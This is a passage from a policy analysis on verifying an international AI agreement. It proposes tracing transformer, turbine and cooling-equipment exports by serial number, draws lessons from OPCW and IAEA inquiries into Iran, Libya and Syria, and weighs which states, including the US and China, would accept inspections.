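The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists the causes of discrepancies that states have found after checking their records. Many are clerical. Officials enter litres or tonnes instead of kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" means one thousand five hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others.

Differences in national rules also cause discrepancies. In one of the OPCW's examples, a country requires reports only from companies that each export more than a tonne. It declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes. The missing 1.4 tonnes came from companies that exported too little to have to report. Such differences in national rules and data collection were the most common causes that states identified for 2015, according to an OPCW review. The guidance also calls drafting errors "one of the most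 frequent causes", but gives no percentages.

The next table shows which of these causes would recur if states reported machines instead of chemicals. The judgements about machines are estimates, since nobody has tried this yet.

| Cause in the OPCW's guidance | Would it recur with machinery? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in units and decimal marks | Less often for the number of units, but easily for their ratings | Copy the rating from the nameplate |
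| Misidentified goods | Yes, especially for CDUs and for turbines sold with generators | Technical descriptions and serial numbers |
| Shipments around the end of the year | Yes with yearly totals, no with serial numbers | Report each unit |
| Different national thresholds | Yes, unless all states use the same rule | One threshold per unit, whatever the size of the seller |
| Transit countries entered as destinations | Yes | Report the place of use and the route |
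| Free zones | Yes, probably often | Make the zone's operator report |
| No declaration from one side | Yes | Routine import reports and nil returns |

A large transformer often has two or three power ratings, because it can carry more power when its fans are running. The exporter might report 100 MVA and the importer 60 MVA for the same machine, and both figures would be correct. The agreement should require both to report the highest rating on the nameplate.

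The OPCW describes a problem with declarations of mixtures that would also occur with turbines. One state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, and the other declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but the comparison produces three discrepancies. Similarly, one customs service may record a generating set where another records a turbine and a generator.

Free zones could be the most troublesome cause of mismatches. The OPCW notes that chemicals sometimes enter or leave a free port without the knowledge of the government that has jurisdiction over it. A dealer in a free zone could buy transformers, store them for a few months and sell them to a customer in another country. The exporter would have reported the free zone as the destination in good faith. The agreement should require the zone's host government to report when equipment enters and leaves the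 zone, even if no one pays duty on it there.

Annual export and import totals can differ even when both countries report correctly, because some shipments leave in one year and arrive in the next. If a transformer spends six weeks in transit, this will happen to about 12 per cent of shipments. If one country ships nine transformers a year to another, and each leaves on a random date, there is a two-thirds chance that at least one will be in transit at New Year. The two countries' totals for the year would then usually differ. In practice, factories send several units together, which lowers the chance, and arrivals from the previous year will sometimes cancel out the difference.

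Quarterly totals would worsen the mismatch between reported exports and declared arrivals, because about 46 per cent of shipments would leave in one quarter and arrive in a later one. With serial numbers, the verification body can match a December export with a January arrival however often states report. It would still need to allow for transit time before counting a unit as missing.

Matching by serial number can also fail. A clerk can type the letter O instead of a zero. A large transformer travels without its oil, and some of its parts may follow in separate crates, so customs officers may record several consignments for one machine. A violator could also fit a false nameplate, but the maker's test records would still contain the original number. The violator would then have to account for what looks like a second transformer, or get the supplier to cooperate.

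### What customs statistics add

Customs services already produce a crude version of this comparison, called mirror statistics, by setting one country's recorded exports beside its partner's recorded imports. The two figures seldom agree exactly, and many of the reasons are innocent.

The most regular difference is in value. Exporters usually record what the goods are worth when they leave, while importers add freight and insurance. If these add 8 per cent, a transformer that leaves South Korea at $2 million arrives in Saudi Arabia at $2.16 million. Countries also tend to record exports by the last known destination and imports by the country of origin. If the transformer waits in a free zone in the Emirates on the way, South Korea may record an export to the Emirates, the Emirates may record nothing, and Saudi Arabia may record an import from South Korea. Neither the South Korean record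 nor the Saudi one would then have a match.

The two estimates of world trade in large transformers in 2023 may show the difference in value between import and export records. If the IEA's $13.5 billion includes both imports and exports, and OEC's $6.56 billion is close to the value of exports, imports would be $6.94 billion, or 6 per cent more. Freight and insurance could easily account for that. The records of individual countries may match less well, because trade that two countries attribute to different partners still adds up correctly in the world total.

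Mirror statistics are therefore a poor way to find four transformers, but a better way to find a supplier that has stopped reporting. If a country's partners record $500 million of imports from it and its export reports list equipment worth $200 million, freight costs can't plausibly account for the difference. Because the statistics are public or nearly so, the verification body could run this check every year without permission.

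### Who should see the reports

The simplest rule is that only the verification body sees states' reports. The OPCW handles chemical declarations in roughly this way, and it protects confidentiality even when it asks about discrepancies. If a state emails the OPCW to explain an unusual cause, the guidance tells it to leave out the other country's name and use only the case code. Anything confidential must go through the OPCW's secure exchange system or be delivered by hand to its headquarters.

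These precautions work only if governments use them. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* describes a secure online database where firms enter their declarations, which officials then submit through the OPCW's system. By the end of May 2025, 43 of the 101 states that eventually filed 2024 declarations had used that system. An AI agreement could make a secure channel compulsory from the start, since there would be no older filing practices to accommodate.

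Exporters and importers should file separately, without seeing each other's figures. Showing recipients the export reports might help them correct mistakes before anyone becomes suspicious, but it would ruin the check. A state that could see which transformers its suppliers had reported would also know which ones they had forgotten. It could send those to a hidden site and adjust its facility declaration to fit the rest. When the verification body needs to ask a state a question, it should reveal only as much as the question requires.

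When a verification body asks a recipient about a shipment, the recipient learns that the shipment has attracted attention. The body could make its questions less revealing by also asking about some ordinary deliveries each month, so that a letter about three transformers would not by itself be a warning.

The case for letting other parties see the data is stronger, because an intelligence service might recognise an address that means nothing to an international official. But the parties would include commercial rivals and military opponents, and a file of transformer addresses would be valuable to both. Instead, a party that suspects a site could give the verification body the site's coordinates, and the body would check them against the reports without telling the party what it found. All parties could also receive yearly totals in MVA for each pair of countries, which would be enough for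 them to notice if a large exporter had almost stopped reporting.

### Two suppliers, one recipient and three declared sites

Suppose state A exports transformers, and state B exports gas turbines and CDUs. The recipient has declared three AI facilities. North draws 300 MW from the grid, Coast draws 60 MW from the grid, and Desert uses 100 MW from its own turbines. Over three years the verification body receives these export reports.

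| Equipment | Place of use in the export reports | Comparison with the recipient's documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 transformers of 110 MVA, 154 CDUs | North | Fits. Three transformers can carry the load |
| 2 transformers of 80 MVA, 31 CDUs | Coast | Fits. One transformer can carry the load |
| 10 turbines of 16 MW, 52 CDUs | Desert | Fits. Capacity is 60 per cent above the load |
| 5 transformers of 40 MVA | The national grid company | Import reports name five substations |
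| 3 transformers of 70 MVA, 67 CDUs | A plot in an industrial park | No declared facility. Import reports list the units as "in storage" |

The body's computer first matches serial numbers. One of the grid company's transformers left A on 10 December and arrived on 21 January, which causes no difficulty. The recipient has entered the ten turbines as generating sets, but their serial numbers match those in B's reports. One CDU seems to be missing until somebody notices a mistyped digit in its serial number.

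The computer then adds up the equipment at each address. North needs 316 MVA for its load and has 440 MVA, a normal margin when one transformer is a spare. The totals for Coast and Desert are also normal. The tolerance has to allow for a spare unit, because a fixed percentage would flag Coast, where two transformers provide more than twice the capacity needed.

At the industrial park, by contrast, two of the three transformers can supply about 133 MW if the third is a spare. If the 67 CDUs include the same margin as at North, a fifth more than the load requires, they suit a site of about 131 MW. The two suppliers reported separately, and the estimates agree closely. A site of that size could run about 80,000 H100s and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly five months.

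There could still be an innocent explanation. The recipient may be building a supercomputer for its weather service, or a data centre that it does not have to declare until it installs the chips. But the verification body now knows which site to ask about.

The recipient imported 1,010 MVA of transformers, of which 600 MVA went to declared AI facilities. If exports had been reported only as yearly totals, the remaining 410 MVA would have looked like ordinary investment in a growing grid.

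The recipient could try to hide the bundle by declaring the three transformers and 67 CDUs as spares at North. That site would then have seven transformers totaling 650 MVA for a load that needs 316 MVA, a mismatch that an automated check would detect immediately.

A cleverer recipient would declare North as a 430 MW site. Seven transformers and 221 CDUs are about right for that capacity, so comparing the documents would reveal no discrepancy. Only a visit to North could expose the lie, because an inspector with the list of serial numbers would find three transformers and 67 CDUs missing. Matching works best if recipients know that inspectors will sometimes count the equipment at declared sites.

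The example also makes detection easier by having both suppliers name the same plot. If the buyer had sent the transformers to a utility and the CDUs to a university, the verification body would have seen two deliveries that looked harmless. If B had refused to join the exchange, the body would have seen only three transformers in an industrial park, where transformers are common.

### How many discrepancies to expect each year

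Roughly 3,300 large transformers may cross a border each year. If 70 per cent of them produced a discrepancy, the verification body would have about 2,300 cases a year from transformers alone. An analyst who settled ten a week could handle about 460 a year, so the work would need five analysts, which is affordable. The greater danger is that, after seeing thousands of typing errors, the analysts will assume that every discrepancy is one.

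The chemical rate applies to yearly totals, however, so it is fairer to apply it to totals here too. If 18 exporting countries each sold to 20 others, they would produce 360 totals and about 250 discrepancies. That would mean fewer letters, but each would concern about nine transformers, and the recipient would have to find out which of them had caused the discrepancy.

If exporters and recipients report separately and include serial numbers, the best comparison is Schedule 1 chemicals, where the two sides' reports did not match for about 5 per cent of transfers. The same rate here would give 165 mismatches a year, but that rate comes from only 39 transfers, so the true one could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to 17 per cent, or about 20 to 570 mismatches. Schedule 1 chemicals go to a few closely watched laboratories. Transformer makers and grid companies would probably be less careful,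 at least at first, so a few hundred mismatches a year seems a reasonable guess.

| Method | Assumed rate | Cases a year for transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical rate applied to every unit | 70% of 3,300 units | 2,310 |
| Yearly totals for each pair of countries | 70% of 360 totals | About 250, each covering about nine units |
| Serial numbers, reports from both sides | 5% of 3,300 units | 165 (about 20 to 570) |

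The 165 cases concern only whether a transformer arrived where its maker sent it. Serial numbers do not show what a transformer is for. One whose papers match may still be at a site with no obvious need for it, and the verification body would have to deal with such sites as well.

Facility declarations would contain mistakes as well. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial plants and in 108 cases recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three further visits were unnecessary because declaration errors had made the plants look eligible for inspection. At the same rate, 54 of every 100 declared AI facilities would need a correction to their declarations. Until the state made those corrections, some facilities would appear to have too many transformers or too few.

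Two friendly governments could test the 5 per cent figure without any agreement. South Korea, for example, sells large transformers to the United States. Korean manufacturers could list the serial numbers of the transformers they shipped last year, American buyers could list those they received, and one person could count the matches in a spreadsheet.

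## Following up equipment that no declaration explains

The three transformers and 67 coolant distribution units in the industrial park would suit an AI facility of about 131 MW, but the recipient says they are in storage. Nobody has yet followed up this kind of equipment under an international agreement, so the procedure has to be adapted from the IAEA's.

On the fast schedule assumed earlier, with monthly reports, the verification body would have about three months between the deadline for the recipient's import report (15 March) and the day the chips start running (12 June).

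### From the delivery address to a visit

The body should start by checking its own records. The serial numbers match, so the equipment arrived, but the recorded address could still be wrong. An error of 0.01 degrees in latitude moves a delivery by about a kilometre, which could place it outside a declared site. The address could also belong to a shipping firm's depot that handles goods for a dozen customers, or the recipient's facility declaration could be late. A week should be enough to check all this.

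The body should next ask the exporters for the transformers' voltages and for the place of use in the sales contract, which may differ from the delivery address. A power station needs transformers that raise the voltage, while a factory or data centre needs ones that lower it. Makers often send engineers to supervise installation, so a maker's service department may know where a unit is going even if its sales department doesn't.

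The recipient then has 15 days to explain the equipment and name a place where inspectors can check the explanation. The body should order satellite images both before and after it sends this letter, because a guilty recipient will start removing evidence when the letter arrives.

| Step | Factory | Power station | Stock of spares | AI facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's contract | Industrial buyer, voltage lowered | Electricity company, voltage raised | Ratings match units in service | Voltage lowered, often one spare unit |
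| Recipient's answer | Permit and machinery orders | Generating licence and fuel contract | List of the units to be replaced | Chip order and opening date, or a false story |
| Overhead images | Loading bays, materials, lorries | Stacks, fuel supply, outgoing lines | Unconnected transformers | Rows of coolers, backup generators, little traffic |
| Visit | Machinery that uses the power | Generators | Matching nameplates, bare terminals | Server racks |
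| What closes the case | Machinery accounts for the load | Generators account for the transformers | Seals and a yearly check | A correct declaration and a chip count, if the site is lawful |

The CDUs make most innocent explanations unlikely. A factory or power station could use the transformers but not the CDUs. Spares are a more plausible explanation, but the three declared sites already have spares among their 237 CDUs. The transformers are also too small to serve as spares at North, which needs 316 MVA and would have only 290 MVA with two 110 MVA units and one 70 MVA unit running. Coast could keep one 70 MVA unit as a spare if the voltages match, but it would hardly need three.

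Images could show whether a site is a data centre if it is nearly finished. Removing about 105 MW of heat from the servers takes some 90 air-cooled chillers or 18 large water-cooled ones, with spares, and these are hard to hide unless the operator puts them inside an existing industrial plant. Early in construction, however, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with enrichment plants in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*: during groundwork, nothing specific to enrichment is visible from above. The absence of chillers in an image is therefore not enough reason to close the case.

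Inspectors at the plot would read the nameplates and follow the cables from the transformers to see what they supply. This test could replace environmental sampling. It needs no new technology, which matters because Scher and Thiergart think most AI verification tools still need years of research, and that physical access can often take their place. The recipient could cover screens and labels to protect secrets, provided inspectors can still see whether the hall contains server racks.

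If the transformers really are in storage, the inspectors can seal their terminals. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear goods. In 2004 its inspectors sealed centrifuge components at Natanz to check that Iran had suspended its enrichment work. A broken seal would be a much clearer signal than another letter saying that the transformers are spares. If the transformers have gone, the recipient has to say where, and the inspectors need the right to follow them.

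If the exporters have two weeks to answer, the visit could take place around 25 April, nearly seven weeks before the chips start. Three more exchanges of letters at 15 days each would take up almost all of that time.

### How the IAEA's inquiries went

The Agency's published cases took much longer. In 1991 Iran imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds without reporting them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the supplier state confirmed the transfer only after repeated enquiries, and Iran acknowledged it in February 2003. The Arms Control Association cites a US State Department official who named China as the supplier.

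Iran said it had thought the amount too small to report. The Agency disagreed, and in June 2003 its Director General reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. That was about four months after Iran's admission but twelve years after the shipment. In the United Kingdom's *IAEA Board of Governors, 16-20 June 2003* (2003), British diplomats told the Board that the Agency could pursue its enquiries only once a supplier state had confirmed the delivery.

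That is good evidence for asking suppliers, but the material was uranium, which the importer also had to report. Inspectors could also weigh it, and they found one cylinder lighter than Iran had declared. Iran attributed 1.9 kilograms of missing material to leaking valves.

Another Iranian case began with magnets for the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge. Iran had said that it made all its P-2 components itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) reported that Iran now admitted importing some magnets from Asian suppliers. A private Iranian company had also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 more and hinted at larger orders. The Agency asked how this fitted a research programme that Iran had described as small.

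The answer took almost three and a half years. The company's owner said he had obtained 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers had cancelled the orders. Inspectors had visited the workshop and examined the contract, progress reports and logbooks, and the Agency had its own information on procurement enquiries. According to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), the Agency concluded that Iran's account of its declared P-2 work was consistent with these findings. It could not substantiate an earlier indication that Iran had acquired P-2 centrifuges or components before 2002.

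An export report would have covered at most the 150 magnets that were shipped. The case was alarming because of the tens of thousands of others that never were, and only suppliers or intermediaries could have revealed those.

Libya disclosed its secret nuclear programme in December 2003. In *Unfair Trade* (2009), Tarvainen, who then headed the Agency's nuclear trade analysis unit, writes that the Agency had noticed weak indications beforehand but did not know whether they were important. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which used firms and other entities in 13 countries.

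The Agency then spent nearly five years reconstructing the purchases from interviews with network members, information from manufacturers, and shipping and payment papers. The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) recounts that network members revealed in 2007 that Libya's contacts with them went back further than it had admitted, and Libya revised its account. Some uranium compounds had arrived in containers with false labels, and the Agency never established where all the material came from.

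Syria is the closest parallel to the industrial park because much of the evidence concerned goods with ordinary uses. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour. In June 2008, according to IAEA (2011), the Agency asked Syria about pumping equipment and large purchases of graphite and barite, a mineral used in both radiation shielding and drilling fluid. Syria replied that the building had been for missiles and that the purchases were civilian.

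In IAEA (2010), the Agency assessed that the goods "could support the construction of a reactor", though it could not exclude a non-nuclear use for the building. Later that year it found that Syria's explanation of the barite did not match other information. In May 2011 it called the building "very likely" a reactor. By then its evidence also included uranium particles from the site and features of the building.

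The Agency could not be certain until Syria's government changed. Inspectors visited in August 2026, and the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the Agency as saying it could establish that the former authorities had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The new authorities had themselves pointed inspectors to a second site, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The Board closed the case in September 2026, 18 years after the first questions about the purchases.

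| Case | Main source of the information | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, uranium | Supplier state, after repeated enquiries | 12 years from import to admission, then 4 months | Failure to report |
| Iran, magnets | Iranian answers, the company's records, procurement information | About 3½ years | Account of declared work consistent with the Agency's findings |
| Libya | Libya itself, then network members and manufacturers | Nearly 5 years after disclosure | Non-compliance, some gaps left |
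| Syria | Procurement information, site evidence, finally a new government | 3 years to "very likely", 18 to confirmation | Failure to report |

The Agency does not credit a routine report of equipment exports in its published account of any of these cases. The supplier's confirmation in the uranium case comes closest, but the Agency had to ask for it repeatedly.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of export reports. Iran and Libya began applying the Additional Protocol only in late 2003, after most of the purchases, and a smuggling network does not report its shipments. Cases resolved quietly using export reports would not be among the famous ones, and Goodman and Stern say that comparing the reports has driven investigations. But an AI agreement that gave its verification body export reports and no right to question manufacturers would leave out the kind of evidence that was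 most useful in Libya.

### Open trade data and refused orders

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how Agency analysts compare declarations with the United Nations' Comtrade database, national statistics and industry websites. They monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly, and look into goods with many uses, such as lasers and carbon fibre, case by case. They compare quantities, dates, suppliers and recipients, and pick out the transactions that don't fit.

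Janssens and colleagues would also look for unusual prices and trade patterns. They see anomalies as a reason to investigate further but, like Hooper, regard dual-use goods as weaker evidence. Some countries publish no usable data. Where data exist, a search of Comtrade might show that a small state's imports of large transformers had tripled, but not where in the country they went.

Companies can supply more useful details. In 2006 the Agency began asking states and companies for information about suspicious purchases, and by the end of 2007 it had contacted some 20 states. The reasoning, according to Tarvainen, is that a secret programme has to buy sensitive goods on the open market and leaves traces when it does. Several states told the Agency about exports they had refused and enquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not regularly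 share its members' refusals with the Agency.

The scheme is voluntary, so it works best where governments and companies want to help. Tarvainen warns that a state may itself be behind the secret programme. He also says that safeguards declarations don't provide the data needed to analyse smuggling networks.

Transformer makers turn customers away for lack of factory space, so a refused transformer order would mean much less than a refused order for centrifuge magnets. The reason for the refusal would matter more than the refusal itself. A maker could tell the verification body when a buyer won't name the place of use, rejects the maker's installation engineers, or asks to split an order between several firms for no commercial reason. These reports would also cover domestic orders.

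### Accusing an innocent importer, or clearing a guilty one

If the body wrongly accuses an importer, the importer may lose customers and its government may stop cooperating. Other governments will wonder whether their own factories will be accused next. If the body clears a guilty importer, its site could finish a forbidden training run within months. Discovering the site afterwards would not undo the training, because someone can copy the finished model and take it elsewhere. The clearance would also reassure other states when they had reason to worry.

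How sure the body needs to be of a site's guilt depends on the action it is considering. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent site and M the harm from missing a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is greater than F/(F + M). If missing a guilty site is 100 times as harmful as a needless visit, the body should visit when the probability is above about 1 per cent. If a false public accusation is as harmful as missing a guilty site, the body should make an accusation only when the probability is above 50 per cent.

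Under the assumed figures for a year's imports, about seven sites have unexplained transformers and CDUs, and each has roughly a 12 per cent chance of being the hidden facility. The body should therefore visit all seven and accuse none beforehand. If a visit would miss a hidden facility one time in ten, a clean visit lowers the chance that a site is the hidden facility to a little over 1 per cent. That is low enough to close the case for a year, but a second visit later would be sensible.

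The body also needs a finding for cases where it can neither confirm nor contradict a state's account. The Agency calls an account "consistent" when it agrees with all the Agency's evidence, and "not inconsistent" when the Agency has too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. Several of the Agency's conclusions on Libya were "not inconsistent". If a state gives a plausible explanation for a transformer that no declaration covers, but the body has not visited the site, it should also find the explanation "not inconsistent" and keep the transformer on the list.

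### When the recipient refuses access

Refusing access delays the verification body even when the recipient later gives in. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and take samples. Iran declined, arguing that such visits were required only under an Additional Protocol. It opened parts of the workshop in March and all of it in May. In three months an operator could remove most of the servers from a data centre, though the transformers would be harder to move.

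Syria resisted for much longer. After the visit in June 2008, it did not provide enough access or information, and IAEA (2009) calls the Agency's work "severely impeded". The Agency eventually drew its conclusion about the reactor without Syria's help, and the Board reported the case to the UN Security Council. IAEA (2012) records that the Agency could not assess what three other Syrian locations were or whether anyone was using them.

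An AI agreement should not wait three years for a finding of "very likely". It should give the recipient a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to admit inspectors or offer an equally good way of checking. After that, refusal should count as a breach, whatever is in the building. Supplier states could then withhold spare parts and further deliveries, and the parties could demand that the recipient switch off its declared clusters until the visit takes place. The same rule should apply to military sites, because a violator would build there if they were exempt. In April 2004 the Agency and Iran could not agree on access to workshops on sites of Iran's Defence Industries Organization, and they did not settle how often inspectors could visit until late May.

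It would be easier to prove that a government refused a visit than that it broke a limit on AI development, because an export report shows only that someone shipped a machine. The buyer may have resold it, or the site may not have to be declared yet. A government might even invent a shipment to embarrass a rival, though the maker's test records and the recipient's import report would help to expose the lie.

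To conclude that a site is an undeclared AI facility, the body needs evidence from the site itself that it holds enough suitable chips, connected and able to run, and that it should have been declared. This evidence would not show what the chips had computed. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a data centre's records of its chip use, partly by rerunning some of the recorded work, to see whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. But the owner of a secret site may have kept no honest records, so an agreement should make failing to declare a site a breach in itself.

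## Judging which states would join and which would refuse

Deadlines and inspection rights bind only the states that accept them. No government has yet had to decide whether to join an AI agreement of this kind, so the best evidence on who would refuse is which states have refused the Additional Protocol and why.

### Who has accepted the Additional Protocol

On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. The other six were the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India.

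By June 2026 the count had risen from 138 to 140, according to Japan's statement to the Agency's Board, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) names the two new states as Guinea and Somalia. Adding the same six states brings the total to 146.

The count is now rising slowly. It was 137 at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, so three states with comprehensive agreements joined in about eighteen months. None of the three has a significant nuclear industry.

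A Swedish-funded survey of 20 states from 2018 found that the benefits of the protocol outweighed the burdens. It asked only states that had joined, so it can't explain why others stay out. But the survey and the American estimate of six and a half hours a year per respondent both make paperwork an unlikely reason. The states that stay out mostly talk about other countries' behaviour.

### Four states that have stayed out

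Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, the standard for all safeguards. Under its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil would accept no additions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, until the nuclear powers had made progress on giving up their own.

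Argentina builds and exports research reactors. It runs a joint inspection agency with Brazil and has generally wanted the two countries to decide on the Additional Protocol together. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has accepted a regional arrangement like theirs in place of a protocol when a state buys enrichment technology, so neither country loses much trade by refusing.

Egypt, where Russia is building four power reactors, has long said that it will accept no further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. At the Agency's General Conference in September 2025, it proposed a resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear activities in the Middle East, which 120 countries backed, according to Gulf Times' *IAEA adopts resolution on safeguards for all nuclear facilities in Middle East*. Because Egypt objects to Israel's exemption, the Agency could not meet the objection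 by changing the protocol.

Saudi Arabia is the most useful case for an AI agreement, because the United States, as a supplier, could have insisted on the Additional Protocol and chose not to. American governments had long wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol before buying American reactors. The Trump administration told Congress in November 2025 that it was not pursuing this, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *US Removing Guardrails From Proposed Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The two governments signed a nuclear deal without the protocol in July 2026. In early December the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington research group, expected the deal to come into force within the month, according to its *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

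The deal's own inspection rules let inspectors visit any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* quotes the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as calling this "a very satisfactory outcome" for the specific agreement, though he added that the protocol gives more access. These visits apply only at declared sites, so they would be little help in finding a hidden one.

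The Saudi government's reasons are less clear than Egypt's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that if Iran obtained a nuclear weapon, "we have to get one", and a state that wants to keep that option has a motive to limit inspections. The kingdom could also bargain. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes that the kingdom had long said it might work with China or Russia instead of the United States, and that those countries have different non-proliferation standards.

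Transformer suppliers would face the same threat. If South Korea and Germany sold large transformers only to members of an AI agreement, a buyer who disliked the condition could order from China, which already accounts for about a quarter of the trade.

### How Iran stopped

A state can also join and then leave. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and later agreed to apply it under the 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. President Trump took the United States out of that deal in 2018. On 15 February 2021 Iran wrote to the Agency that it would stop applying the protocol eight days later, according to a timeline by KVIA, an American television station.

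An AI agreement could require a year's notice of withdrawal, with reports and visits continuing during that year. A government could still stop complying sooner, but it would be openly breaking the agreement, and the other parties could respond before work at a hidden site was finished. Iran could lawfully stop applying the Additional Protocol because its commitment was provisional. Negotiators in a hurry would be tempted to apply an AI agreement provisionally too, since ratification takes years.

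Iran's case also shows that a participant's conduct can depend on what another state does. If the United States and China were both members and one withdrew, the other would probably soon stop reporting its exports.

### What the nuclear-weapon states accepted

The five nuclear-weapon states all have protocols, but each could choose what went into its own. When the Board approved the model text in 1997, it asked the Agency to negotiate separately with each of the five. Each state would accept the measures it had itself identified as useful for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons or making safeguards more efficient.

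The United Kingdom's text, for example, concentrates on measures that could help the Agency find undeclared activities in countries without nuclear weapons, such as reporting British nuclear exports and joint research with those countries. It was never meant to show whether Britain had a secret weapons plant, since Britain is already known to make nuclear weapons.

The United States went further and adopted the whole model text, but with an exclusion that lets it withhold access and information involving activities of "direct national security significance". It decides for itself which activities qualify.

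These concessions did limited damage in the nuclear case because the Agency did not need to establish whether the five had weapons programmes. But under an AI agreement, the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, would be the first places anyone would look for a forbidden training run. If they accepted only the parts of the agreement they chose, the verification body could trace chillers to a university in the Gulf while knowing almost nothing about new data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

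An American-style exclusion would be nearly as bad. Either government could remove a data centre from the exchange by declaring, perhaps truthfully, that it served its armed forces. Other states know the nuclear precedent and would expect both powers to ask for a similar exclusion.

### The United States and China

The judgements below are inferences from each state's nuclear record, its place in the equipment trade and what its government has said about AI. None of the official statements quoted mentions transformers, turbines or chillers.

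The American government's statements are mostly hostile to international control. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which contained no limits on development. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" in November 2026. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI.

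Chinese officials have been more welcoming, at least in general terms. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China and the US, which had just agreed to start an official dialogue, should work together on the "development and governance of AI" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

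The US-China dialogue on AI is the nearest thing to a negotiation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes this passage. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

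Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both leaders called the talks positive but announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account did promise more cooperation on AI.

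The most definite result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, as described by Bessent, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that AI should remain under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement. When a television interviewer asked Trump what minimal safeguards he and Xi had in mind, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

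All this commits a state to much less than telling an international body where a 110 MVA transformer went, because a state uses an incident channel after something has gone wrong and chooses what to say. The channel may still be useful practice for an equipment exchange, which needs many of the same things. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and the channel would last only if they protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that relations between the two countries allow much more than they agreed in September.

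The United States has a further reason to refuse. It imports most of its large transformers and China imports almost none, so an exchange that covered only exports would reveal far more about new American data centres than about Chinese ones. American negotiators would ask China to report its factories' domestic deliveries too.

The United States also has something to gain. It wants to know where Chinese firms use computing power abroad, and reports of cooling equipment arriving in third countries could help, even if only the verification body saw them. It might well favour an exchange that covered every country's sites except its own, which is roughly the position Britain obtained in the nuclear case.

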